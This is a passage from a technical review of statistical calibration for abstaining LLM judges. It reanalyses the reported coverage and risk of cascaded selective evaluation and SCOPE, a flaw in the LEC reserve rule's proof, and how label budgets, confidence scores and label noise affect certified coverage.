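(For ChatArena, the data behind the figure give a mean agreement of 86.2%, while the table on imitated annotators gives 85.8% for what appears to be the same experiment. Using the second number would make the difference slightly larger.)

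The results at the 95% target on TL;DR are also hard to explain. At this target and error level, a judge needs at least 67 accepted labels to pass, even with no disagreements. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo accepted the equivalent of about 35 and 37 on average, so each must have certified nothing in nearly half of the runs or more.

The success rates and the spread between runs don't fit either. Dividing δ by three should make the cascade miss its target in far fewer than 10% of runs, because when one judge's risk exceeds α, the other two will often compensate. Yet the reported success rates are almost all between 90% and 91%, except at the 70% target. Jung and colleagues treat a rate just over 90% as the expected result of δ = 0.10, but dividing δ by three should make it higher.

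If the true disagreement rate is 9.1%, the rate observed among 279 accepted labels has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. That uncertainty should carry over to the thresholds, so agreement should span roughly ten points over 1,000 runs. The reported range on TL;DR is less than four points, from 88.6% to 92.4%. The results for unseen chatbots suggest an even narrower spread. At the 90% target, mean agreement was only 90.1%, yet 90.7% of runs reached the target. The successful runs therefore beat the target by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on average, unless the other runs missed it by a wide margin.

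Two of the baseline results raise questions as well:

- **Mistral-7B alone.** With an uncorrected threshold, it covered 5.6% of TL;DR at the 90% target. As the first judge in the cascade, it covered 15.8%. On ChatArena at 85%, the two figures are 0.0% and 15.0%. A certified threshold can't be looser than an uncorrected one if both use the same confidence score, because any threshold that passes the exact test also has an observed disagreement rate within the target. Different confidence scores could account for this, though not for the differences in the table above.
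- **GPT-4-turbo with its confidence taken literally.** On TL;DR, this baseline reportedly covered 89.6% of items and reached 90% agreement in 42% of splits. But GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on at most 78.8% of TL;DR items in the comparison of confidence scores. Even if it had been wrong about every item it declined, its agreement on the rest would have been only 88%.

Jung and colleagues describe the same calibration procedure and report the same headline figures in the first version of the paper, so a later revision didn't introduce the difference. The difference is still unexplained, and they don't give the number of calibration disagreements at the certified thresholds in either version. Rerunning the original code and recording this number for each split would show whether the thresholds passed the exact test.

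### Using the reported coverage in a forecast

The difference affects how the thresholds were selected. It casts less doubt on the agreement at those thresholds, because Jung and colleagues measured it on separate test items. The pairs of coverage and mean agreement are therefore still useful as approximate points on the cascade's risk–coverage curve, but not as estimates of the coverage that can be certified with 500 labels.

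On TL;DR, the cascade had 9.1% disagreement at 55.7% coverage and 13.9% at 67.6%. Linear interpolation between those points suggests that roughly 58% coverage is attainable at the 90% agreement target. The reported coverage is only about two points lower, a much smaller loss than calibrating on 500 labels should cause.

The equation from the second section gives a more realistic forecast. Between 28.9% and 55.7% coverage, disagreement rises from 4.4% to 9.1%, a slope of about 0.18. The table shows the coverage a developer could typically certify for a single judge with that curve, using 500 labels and testing only the right threshold.

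| Basis for the forecast on TL;DR, 90% target | Coverage | Escalations per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable coverage, interpolated | 58% | 4,200 |
| Coverage reported for the cascade | 55.7% | 4,430 |
| One judge with the same curve, δ = 0.10 | 46% | 5,400 |
| One judge with the same curve, δ = 0.033 | 38% | 6,200 |

A developer who budgets for 4,430 escalations could therefore have to pay for 1,000 to 1,800 more. Even the last two rows are probably optimistic for a real cascade, because they ignore the coverage lost by searching for the threshold and assume all the accepted labels count towards a single test.

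### A rerun with newer judges

The rerun by Jin and colleagues used open-weight judges and an 85% target. One cascade went from Llama3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the other from Mistral-7B to Llama3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the results with the original confidence score. AlpacaEval tests how well chatbots follow instructions, and HH-RLHF contains preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

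| Dataset | Cascade starting with Llama3-8B: coverage | Success rate | Cascade starting with Mistral-7B: coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 42.5% | 37.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Only two of the eight success rates reach the 90% target. Coverage in those two cases is 34.1% and 51.8%, below the 63.2% and 67.6% that Jung and colleagues reported at the same target on ChatArena and TL;DR. The judges and some of the data differ, so the comparison doesn't show which figures are more typical.

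The cascade starting with Mistral-7B had higher coverage but a lower success rate than the other cascade on all four datasets. On Chatbot Arena, its coverage was 84.8%, compared with 51.8% for the other cascade, but it missed the agreement target in about a quarter of splits. At least some of its extra coverage therefore came from thresholds that were too loose, and a developer who needed the 90% assurance couldn't have used this cascade.

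## Coverage under guarantees that hold only on average

A developer can get much more coverage from the same labels by accepting a guarantee that may not hold for their own calibration set. SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, is designed to provide the marginal guarantee, which limits disagreement only on average over calibration sets. It needs a much smaller allowance for sampling error, and its average coverage changes little beyond about 200 labels. However, a November 2026 paper showed that SCOPE's rule can fail to keep disagreement within the limit even on average.

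### A reserve in place of a confidence bound

SCOPE's rule works like a reserve of credit. It comes from *LEC* (Linear Expectation Constraints; Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it for question answering.

1. Sort the calibration items from most to least confident.
2. Go down the list, adding α to the reserve for each verdict that matches the human label and subtracting 1 − α for each that doesn't.
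3. Choose the loosest threshold at which the reserve is at least 1. If there is none, abstain on everything.

With α = 0.10, a correct verdict adds 0.1 to the reserve and an error removes 0.9, so one error cancels nine correct verdicts. A judge that disagrees with people on exactly 10% of the accepted items has a reserve of zero. The required reserve of 1 covers a single new item, which can lower the reserve by at most 0.9.

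In the example from the first section, the judge answered 250 calibration items and disagreed with the human labels on 15. The 235 agreements add 23.5 to the reserve and the 15 disagreements subtract 13.5, leaving 10. The threshold would still pass with up to 24 disagreements.

| Calibration items accepted | Disagreements SCOPE allows at α = 0.10 | Disagreements the exact test allows at δ = 0.10 |
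|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 38 | 2 | 1 |
| 104 | 9 | 6 |
| 250 | 24 | 18 |
| 500 | 49 | 40 |

Ten error-free verdicts are enough for SCOPE, but they are weak evidence about any one threshold. A judge with a true risk of 20% would give ten correct verdicts in a row about 11% of the time.

SCOPE allows exactly one disagreement fewer than the uncorrected baseline, which accepts any threshold with an observed disagreement rate of at most α. With n labels and coverage c, the margin is 1/(nc). For 250 accepted items, that is 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the exact test. SCOPE's margin also shrinks faster as labels are added, in proportion to 1/n rather than the exact test's 1/√n.

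For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, a typical set of 200 labels gives about 44% coverage under SCOPE and 18% under the exact test. With 500 labels, coverage rises to about 48% under SCOPE and 36% under the exact test. The attainable coverage is 50%, so SCOPE then falls only about 2 percentage points short.

### Coverage with 1,000 labels

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on 2,000 items from each of three benchmarks, using half of them for calibration and averaging over 1,000 random splits. The table shows each judge's coverage at a 10% target and, in brackets, its disagreement rate if it answers every item.

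| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% (26.2%) | 59.4% (19.3%) | 43.0% (23.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% (23.4%) | 89.2% (12.6%) | 46.6% (21.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% (21.6%) | 98.3% (10.6%) | 55.1% (20.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% (23.3%) | 93.5% (12.0%) | 58.3% (19.0%) |

Average risk was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve cases, so disagreement was close to the most the target permits. Coverage was much lower on harder material. On JudgeBench, where the two smaller Qwen judges got about 40% of items wrong, they covered 2.3% and 11.4% of items.

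SCOPE often had higher coverage than the uncorrected baseline. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, covered 24.6% of MT-Bench with SCOPE and 10.2% with the baseline. The two systems use different confidence scores, and SCOPE's scores ranked the items better. The calibration rule can't explain the higher coverage, because SCOPE's rule is stricter and allows one fewer disagreement at every threshold.

Badshah and colleagues' comparison with the method of Jung and colleagues has the same problem. They reran the method with single judges on MT-Bench and got coverage between 17% and 23%. Their confidence score had only three possible values, so the method could do little except accept the items on which all five simulated annotators agreed. Much of the difference in coverage may therefore come from the score.

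Wang, Aniri and colleagues compare the reserve rule and the exact bound more cleanly, using the same scores and labels for both. They calibrated on half of 8,000 trivia questions and measured the share of a model's correct answers that each method accepted. At a 10% target, the reserve rule accepted 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and the exact bound accepted 52.2%. For Vicuna-7B, the shares were 65.1% and 56.9%. Both methods accepted everything from Llama-3.1-70B, which was accurate enough to need no abstention. Even with about 4,000 labels, the choice of guarantee can change the share of correct answers accepted by about eight points.

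The reserve also suits cascades, because two models can share one reserve with no δ to divide between them. At a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20.3% of items alone, and a cascade with Llama-3.1-8B as the second model answered 33.9%. When Wang, Aniri and colleagues calibrated the two models separately, the cascade missed its target.

### From 50 to 1,000 labels

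Badshah and colleagues also varied the number of calibration labels at a 10% target and averaged the results over 500 splits. Each cell shows average coverage, then average risk.

| Judge and benchmark | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 18.9 / 5.7% | 22.3 / 7.3% | 23.4 / 8.4% | 24.9 / 9.6% | 24.8 / 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 46.7 / 7.6% | 54.9 / 8.9% | 57.9 / 9.5% | 59.1 / 9.8% | 59.0 / 9.8% |
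| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 25.9 / 6.2% | 32.0 / 7.7% | 37.5 / 9.0% | 41.9 / 9.8% | 43.4 / 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 47.3 / 6.4% | 54.1 / 8.1% | 53.3 / 9.0% | 52.3 / 9.7% | 50.6 / 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 79.5 / 7.6% | 84.3 / 8.8% | 87.2 / 9.4% | 89.0 / 9.8% | 89.1 / 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 37.3 / 6.4% | 49.5 / 8.1% | 49.0 / 8.8% | 48.0 / 9.6% | 46.6 / 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MT-Bench | 35.4 / 6.9% | 42.8 / 8.2% | 48.7 / 9.4% | 50.7 / 9.9% | 50.6 / 10.0% |
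| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 85.5 / 7.1% | 92.6 / 8.2% | 95.6 / 9.0% | 97.7 / 9.6% | 98.2 / 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Chatbot Arena | 38.0 / 7.1% | 47.1 / 8.6% | 51.2 / 9.2% | 53.9 / 9.7% | 55.2 / 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 36.0 / 6.9% | 44.2 / 8.5% | 49.9 / 9.4% | 54.1 / 10.0% | 54.8 / 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 74.3 / 7.4% | 84.9 / 8.6% | 90.1 / 9.3% | 92.7 / 9.8% | 93.3 / 9.8% |
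| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 43.1 / 7.5% | 52.0 / 8.9% | 55.7 / 9.4% | 57.9 / 9.8% | 58.4 / 10.0% |

Badshah and colleagues conclude that 200 labels are enough for coverage close to its long-run value. This is true of average coverage. In all twelve rows, coverage at 200 labels is within six points of coverage at 1,000. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, coverage is 49.9% at 200 labels and 54.8% at 1,000.

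This judge would need far more labels for a calibration-conditional guarantee. A straight line between its results at the 5% and 10% targets gives a rough risk–coverage curve. On that curve, the exact test at δ = 0.10 would typically certify about 36% coverage with 1,000 labels and none with 200.

On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, Qwen2.5-14B's coverage peaks at 49.5% with 100 labels and falls to 46.6% with 1,000. With 1,000 labels, risk is almost at the 10% target, so attainable coverage is probably close to 47%. If so, an average of 49.5% means that many of the 100-label calibration sets led to coverage above the attainable level, where the true risk exceeds 10%. The extra labels removed these chance results, so the drop in coverage doesn't mean the judge became less useful.

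A single developer's result can differ considerably from the average. Badshah and colleagues report that Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, had an average risk of 9.8% on MT-Bench with 1,000 labels, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 47% of splits had a measured risk above 10%, and about 17% were above 12%. Some of this variation comes from the test items, because the judge answered only about 380 per split, and a sample of that size would alone give a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

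For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, the true risk at each threshold is known, so there is no test noise to allow for. The table gives the chance that SCOPE's rule accepts each of the thresholds at which true risk is 10% and 12%. The chance of ending up with at least that much risk is slightly higher, because the rule may reject that threshold but accept a looser one.

| Labels | Typical coverage | Chance of accepting a true risk of 10% | Chance of accepting a true risk of 12% |
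|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44% | 45% | 21% |
| 500 | 48% | 47% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 48% | 6% |

With 200 labels, nearly half of developers would have a true risk above the 10% target, and about one in five would have a true risk of 12% or more.

### A case in which the average exceeds the target

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the fault in *LEC*. They constructed a case in which the reserve rule misses its average target, and calculated the result exactly. Zhiyuan Wang is the first author of both papers.

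Their model is always right on its most confident 10% of items, always wrong on the next 10%, right on the following 40%, and wrong on the last 40%. The target error rate is 20%, and there are 25 labels. A correct answer adds 0.2 to the reserve and an error removes 0.8.

True risk passes 20% when coverage reaches 12.5%, and climbs to 50% at 20% coverage. It then falls as correct answers accumulate, is at or below the target between 50% and 62.5% coverage, and rises again after that. A threshold in this second safe region would meet the target, but the rule has to find it with 25 labels. The table shows what happens with four possible calibration sets.

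| Calibration items in the four bands | Reserve after the third band | Approximate coverage chosen | True risk there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 10, 10 | 0.0 | none | no verdicts |
| 3, 2, 10, 10 | 1.0 | 56% | 17.7% |
| 3, 1, 12, 9 | 2.2 | 64% | 21.9% |
| 3, 0, 13, 9 | 3.2 | 68% | 26.5% |

In the third set, only one item happened to fall in the second band, where the model is always wrong. The reserve therefore still allows one error from the last band, and the threshold moves into a region where every further answer is wrong. In the last set, the reserve allows two. When a set has one error too many, the model abstains on every item, which leaves no verdicts that could bring the average down.

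Wang, Ye and colleagues summed over all 3,276 ways in which 25 items can fall into the four bands, weighting each by its probability. The rule abstains completely for 54% of calibration sets. Over all sets, coverage is 26.0%, and 20.8% of accepted answers are wrong, above the 20% target. The excess is small, and finding this example took a search through 33 settings. Taken literally, the published formula places the threshold at the next calibration score instead of the last one that passed, which raises the error rate to 25.0%.

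The problem arises even in a simpler case. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 12% of items at every level of confidence, and the target is 10%. The ten most confident calibration items will contain no errors about 28% of the time, so SCOPE will accept some threshold at least that often. Whichever threshold it accepts, 12% of the resulting verdicts will be wrong. Calibration sets that lead to abstention add no verdicts, so the overall error rate is also 12%.

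No other calibration rule could do better for this judge, except one that never accepts anything. A marginal guarantee on accepted verdicts therefore can't hold for every judge without a further assumption. The calibration-conditional guarantee doesn't have this problem. It limits how often a developer certifies such a judge, but not the error rate after certification.

### The step that fails

The proof in *SCOPE* considers the n calibration items together with one new item. Because their order is random, any of the n + 1 items could have been the new one. Badshah and colleagues conclude that the new item's expected effect on the reserve equals the average effect of all n + 1 items at the chosen threshold. *LEC* takes the same step.

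This would be correct if the threshold depended on all n + 1 items in the same way. But the rule used only the n calibration items, and chose a threshold at which their errors were few enough. The new item had no influence on that choice, so its expected effect can be worse than the average for the calibration items.

The proof also assumes that the calibration items always leave a reserve of at least 1, but the reserve is zero when no threshold passes and the judge abstains on everything.

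Ordinary conformal risk control avoids the first difficulty because its loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Removing one item from the data then changes the threshold in a predictable direction, and the proof can allow for the worst case. With an abstaining judge, a stricter threshold may remove errors or correct verdicts, so this proof doesn't apply.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces that argument with a condition on stability. It asks how many places the threshold moves in the ranked list when one item is removed. If K is the largest such move, the expected loss can exceed its limit by at most

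2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where E[K] is the average of K over data sets. K is large when the running disagreement rate hovers around α, because one item can then decide between thresholds that are far apart. With a good confidence score, the rate crosses α once and moves away, so Angelopoulos expects K to be small in practice. He suggests estimating it by resampling the labels, although Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that this estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

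At low coverage, a small excess in expected loss can become a large excess in disagreement risk, because the loss is averaged over all items, including those the judge declines, while the risk is averaged only over accepted verdicts. Wang, Ye and colleagues show that an excess of β in the loss can become an excess of β/c in the risk, where c is average coverage. If β is half a percentage point, the excess risk can be one point at 50% coverage and ten points at 5%.

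### Risk measured in experiments

Although SCOPE's proof is faulty, average risk under its thresholds stayed at or below 10% in every test where the calibration and test items came from the same benchmark and the labels were clean. The judges in those tests had informative confidence scores, unlike the judge with a constant 12% error rate.

However, Badshah and colleagues calculate the risk on each split and then take the mean, whereas the guarantee concerns all errors divided by all accepted verdicts. In their test with noisy labels, they report zero risk where coverage is zero, so splits in which the judge abstains completely apparently count as error-free. If the judge with the 12% error rate gave verdicts on only 60% of splits, this method would produce a mean risk of 7.2%.

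With 1,000 labels, the difference is probably slight. For Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, giving more weight to splits with higher coverage could raise the average from 9.8% to at most 10.2%.

It may matter more with 100 labels. Qwen2.5-14B covered 54.1% of MT-Bench with an average risk of 8.1% when calibrated on 100 labels, and 50.6% with a risk of 9.8% when calibrated on 1,000. The same judge can't normally answer more items and make fewer errors, so coverage and risk must both have been high on some splits and very low on others. A disagreement rate of even 15% on the additional 3.5 points of coverage would push overall risk above 10%, and this judge's average disagreement rate beyond the first 50.6% of items is about 37%. Its pooled risk with 100 labels was therefore probably above the 10% target.

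Wang, Ye and colleagues pooled the errors when they tested the original rule on three question-answering datasets, with four models and five targets. The error rate exceeded the target in 21 of 60 cases, 13 of them on TriviaQA. Most of the excesses were small, and only four, all on TriviaQA, were larger than the variation between splits. The largest occurred at a 5% target, where coverage was very low. Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.6% of questions, and 7.3% of those answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B answered 4.9%, with 6.5% wrong. Developers have less reason to worry about exceeding the target if their judge covers half the items than if it covers 3%.

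### What the repair costs

Wang, Ye and colleagues repair the rule by first certifying a threshold as safe on a separate set of labels. They call this threshold an anchor, and use the calibration set to loosen it by a limited amount.

The anchor's margin, η, is its coverage multiplied by the difference between α and its error rate. An anchor that covers 40% of items with a 5% error rate has a margin of 0.02 at a 10% target. The less conservative of their two versions lets the threshold move past at most h further calibration items, where h is approximately

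h = (n + 1) × η / (1 − α)

The anchor's margin determines how many additional items can be answered while keeping the error rate within the target, even if every additional answer is wrong. In one run on CommonsenseQA with a 20% target, a certified margin of 0.0806 and 2,738 calibration labels allowed 275 additional items.

The guarantee still holds mostly on average. With 95% confidence over the certification labels, the average risk across final calibration sets is within the target, but the risk for the one set the developer draws may exceed it.

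Wang, Ye and colleagues compared their method with *Learn then Test*, which does provide that guarantee. They ran Learn then Test with the exact test and a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds. The table shows coverage at a 10% target, averaged over 100 splits. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Dataset and model | Original reserve rule | Repaired rule | *Learn then Test*, calibration labels only | *Learn then Test*, same number of labels as the repair |
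|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 49.3% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 84.6% | 58.0% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 98.1% | 75.0% | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 38.7% | 0% | 19.1% | 29.2% |

The repaired rule keeps about two thirds of the original coverage on CommonsenseQA, between 76% and 91% on ARC-Challenge, and none on TriviaQA. *Learn then Test* had higher coverage than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 cases, even with less than half the labels. For a developer who will use one calibrated threshold, it offers a stronger guarantee and usually more coverage.

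The repair also needs more than a few hundred labels. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c and a 10% target, the anchor with the largest margin covers 25% of items, and its margin is only 0.0125. Confirming that this margin is above zero at δ = 0.10 would typically take about 2,550 labels, even if the developer tested only that anchor. With 500 labels, the exact test typically certifies 36% coverage for the same judge.

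## When more labels restore coverage and when something else must change

More labels prevent only some of an abstaining judge's escalations. With a 10% target and 500 labels, the earlier judge with R(c) = 0.2c typically escalates 6,440 of every 10,000 items. With unlimited labels it would still escalate 5,000, so the small calibration set accounts for 1,440.

The other 5,000 escalations come from the judge's errors and its imperfect confidence score. The judge agrees with people on 8,000 of the 10,000 items. A perfect confidence score would rank all 8,000 above every error, and the developer could accept them along with 889 errors before disagreement reached 10%. That would still leave 1,111 escalations. The remaining 3,889 happen because the actual score ranks some errors above correct verdicts.

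| Cause | Escalations per 10,000 items | What would remove them |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes too many errors | 1,111 | A more accurate judge |
| The confidence score ranks items imperfectly | 3,889 | A better score |
| The calibration set is small | 1,440 | More labels |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the shortfall from a perfect ranking more finely, into five parts, one of which is unpredictability in the labels. If people are split on which answer is better, no score can predict which one the label will favor, so some of the 3,889 escalations would remain even with the best possible score.

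Coverage can depend far more on a judge's confidence scores than on its accuracy. In the SCOPE experiments, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on 73.8% of MT-Bench items and Qwen2.5-14B on 76.6%. If their scores had ranked every correct judgment above every wrong one, they could have covered 82% and 85% of items at a 10% error target. They covered 24.6% and 50.4%, using 1,000 labels and a rule that loses little coverage to sampling error. Nearly all of the difference in coverage between the two judges therefore comes from how well their scores ranked the items.

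### Estimating the split from a pilot

A developer can estimate the split before paying for a full calibration set.

1. Label about 200 randomly chosen pairs, run the judge on them and sort them by confidence.
2. Fit a simple curve, such as a straight line, to the disagreement rate at each level of coverage.
3. Find where the curve reaches α. This estimates attainable coverage, and everything beyond it needs a better judge or score.
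4. Put the curve into the equation from the second section, with the planned number of labels. The difference between the result and attainable coverage is the part that more labels could recover.
5. Divide the judge's overall agreement rate by 1 − α to get the coverage that a perfect score would allow.

The estimate is rough. If a pilot finds 40 disagreements in 200 pairs and the developer assumes that the disagreement rate rises in proportion to coverage, the estimated attainable coverage is 50%, with a standard error of about seven points. Estimating it directly from the disagreement rate among the top 100 pairs avoids that assumption but raises the standard error to about 15 points. A developer who uses the pilot to choose which thresholds to test should calibrate on fresh labels.

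The pilot can also show that the target is nearly out of reach, in which case any certificate that is issued is suspect. *Certified by Abstention* proves that when a procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. In one of its simulations, a model with a 22% error rate had to meet an 11% target with 78 labels. Only 0.4% of calibration sets produced a certificate, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The true risk was usually only slightly above the target, but the developer would have had much less assurance than δ = 0.10 seems to imply.

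### How much a better score is worth

A score only has to rank the items well. Rabanser and Papernot stress that rescaling confidence, for example by shrinking every value towards 50%, rarely changes the ranking. Rescaling may make the probabilities more accurate, but the developer will usually certify the same items.

A common measure of ordering is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. The judge with R(c) = 0.2c has an AUROC of 0.71. Suppose a better score changed the curve to R(c) = 0.2c², raising the AUROC to 0.81 with the same 20% disagreement overall. Attainable coverage would rise from 50% to 71%, and typical certified coverage with 500 labels would rise from 36% to 62%. The better score would therefore typically certify more coverage with 500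 labels than the old score could with unlimited labels. It would also lose less coverage to sampling error, because the curve is steeper where it crosses the target.

Jung and colleagues designed their score, Simulated Annotators, to correct overconfidence. They show the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences, ask for a verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. With N simulated annotators, the confidence is

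c(x) = max over y of (1/N) · Σ pⱼ(y | x)

where pⱼ(y | x) is the probability that the judge gives to verdict y after seeing the examples from annotator j. Jung and colleagues usually used five annotators with five examples each. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, the AUROC rose from 0.642 for the model's ordinary probability to 0.723. When they gave the examples random labels, it was still 0.705. Most of the improvement on that dataset therefore came from averaging over several prompts, and little from imitating real people.

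SCOPE's score deals with position bias. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that the first answer is better:

p̄ = (p_forward + p_reverse)/2

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The second line is the entropy, which is highest when p̄ is 0.5. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 98% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 64% and the entropy is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the judge will probably abstain. All the benefit comes from the averaging, because entropy rises steadily as p̄ approaches 0.5 and so gives the same ranking as the distance between p̄ and 0.5.

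Badshah and colleagues compared several scores on MT-Bench. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Confidence score | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the judge states in words | 0.497 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| Vote share of five simulated annotators | 0.594 | 0.600 | not tested |
| Whether the verdict survives swapping the order | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.717 |
| Probability of the verdict, one order | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.741 |
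| Two-order entropy | 0.685 | 0.777 | 0.744 |

The two-order score helped Qwen2.5-14B considerably and Llama-3.1-70B hardly at all. With Skywork-Critic, the specialised judge, it ranked items slightly worse than the one-order probability did on two of three benchmarks. A developer should therefore compare scores on their own pilot data, which requires no extra human labels.

The best choice can also depend on the target. Badshah and colleagues sampled five verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and took the majority. This raised agreement on MT-Bench to 84.3%, but the vote share was worse than chance as a confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.413. They conclude that such a score is unsuitable for selective evaluation. That is right at a 10% target, but at a 20% target a judge using the majority verdict could answer every item, while SCOPE with the same model covered 80.2%.

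Scores trained on a judge's internal activations may do better still. *Certified by Abstention* tested one on models solving school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration labels. When the target was three quarters of each model's overall error rate, the trained score certified about three times as much coverage as one based on output probabilities. For Qwen3.5-4B, it raised coverage from 11% to 39%. Training such a score also takes labels and requires access to the model's internals. Badshah and colleagues point out that a developer with that access could use a trained score in their web-searching judge without changing the guarantee.

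### The rerun on MT-Bench

Badshah and colleagues reran the method of Jung and colleagues on MT-Bench. The table gives each judge's coverage at a 10% target.

| Judge | Rerun of Jung and colleagues' method | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The table doesn't compare the calibration rules alone, because the confidence scores, the allowances for sampling error and the guarantees all differ.

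The score in the rerun was the share of five simulated annotators who voted with the majority, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Jung and colleagues average probabilities instead, so their score can take many more values. (Both papers use the abbreviation "Maj.", but for Jung and colleagues it means that the example labels are majority preferences.)

A score with three possible values has only three thresholds to certify. Suppose the judge with R(c) = 0.2c had a score whose thresholds accepted 20%, 60% and 100% of items. The risk at 60% coverage is 12%, which is above the target, so attainable coverage would be 20%, and no number of labels could raise it. The one advantage of having so few thresholds is that there are fewer chances for an unlucky early failure to end the search.

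Badshah and colleagues attribute the low coverage to this problem, saying the test could in effect admit only the unanimous verdicts. But the percentages are averages over random splits, so 20% could come from a small unanimous group that always passes or a larger one that passes only some of the time. The paper doesn't give the size of the unanimous group.

The previous section estimated that the exact test with SCOPE's score and 1,000 labels would typically certify about 36% coverage for Llama-3.1-70B. On that estimate, the score would account for the rise from 17% to 36%, and the weaker guarantee and its smaller margin would account for the rise from 36% to 54%.

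### When the labels are wrong

Badshah and colleagues tested the effect of careless labelling by flipping a random share of the calibration labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. The table shows SCOPE's coverage on Chatbot Arena at a 10% target.

| Judge | No labels flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6% | 41.3% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
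| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.2% | 27.8% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.4% | 33.1% | 6.4% | 0.9% |

A flipped label makes a right verdict look wrong far more often than it makes a wrong one look right, because most verdicts are right. If the true risk is r and a share ε of labels is flipped, the developer sees a disagreement rate of r + ε(1 − 2r). To keep this at or below α, the true risk has to be at or below

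(α − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

With α = 0.10, the real risk target is 5.6% when 5% of labels are flipped and zero when 10% are flipped. The measured results fit this well. With 5% flipped, risk on the clean test labels was between 4.6% and 5.6% for every judge and benchmark.

More labels of the same quality don't restore the coverage lost to labeling errors. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, a 5% label-flip rate reduces attainable coverage from 50% to 28%, and a typical calibration set certifies nothing until it has about 1,440 labels. A developer with a budget of 1,500 annotations could label 1,500 items once each and would typically certify about 12% coverage. Having three annotators label each of 500 items and taking the majority vote would lower the flip rate to 0.7% and raise typical coverage to about 31%. This assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which is reasonable for slips of attention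 but not for errors caused by misleading instructions.

Random label errors make the developer too cautious, but errors that the judge shares with the annotators make the developer too confident, because wrong verdicts look right. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, looked for shared errors in tests of web page designs. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells predictions of which design will win, so it has a stake in the results, though most of them are unfavourable to its product. Of 336 recorded winners, 44% came from tests without a statistically significant result. The AI judge agreed slightly more with the full set of labels than with the significant ones alone. Dooskin suspects that the judge and the people who compiled the data share the same folk wisdom about web design. The difference was small enough to be chance, but any judge that shares a preference with its annotators,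 such as for longer answers, carries this risk.

### When the labels come from the wrong items

Accurate labels can also mislead if they come from easier or harder items than the judge will face. Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on one benchmark and tested it on another, again at a 10% target.

| Judge | RewardBench labels, Chatbot Arena items: risk | MT-Bench labels, RewardBench items: coverage | RewardBench labels and items: coverage |
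|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9% | 35.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.7% | 58.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.3% | 67.4% | 98.2% |
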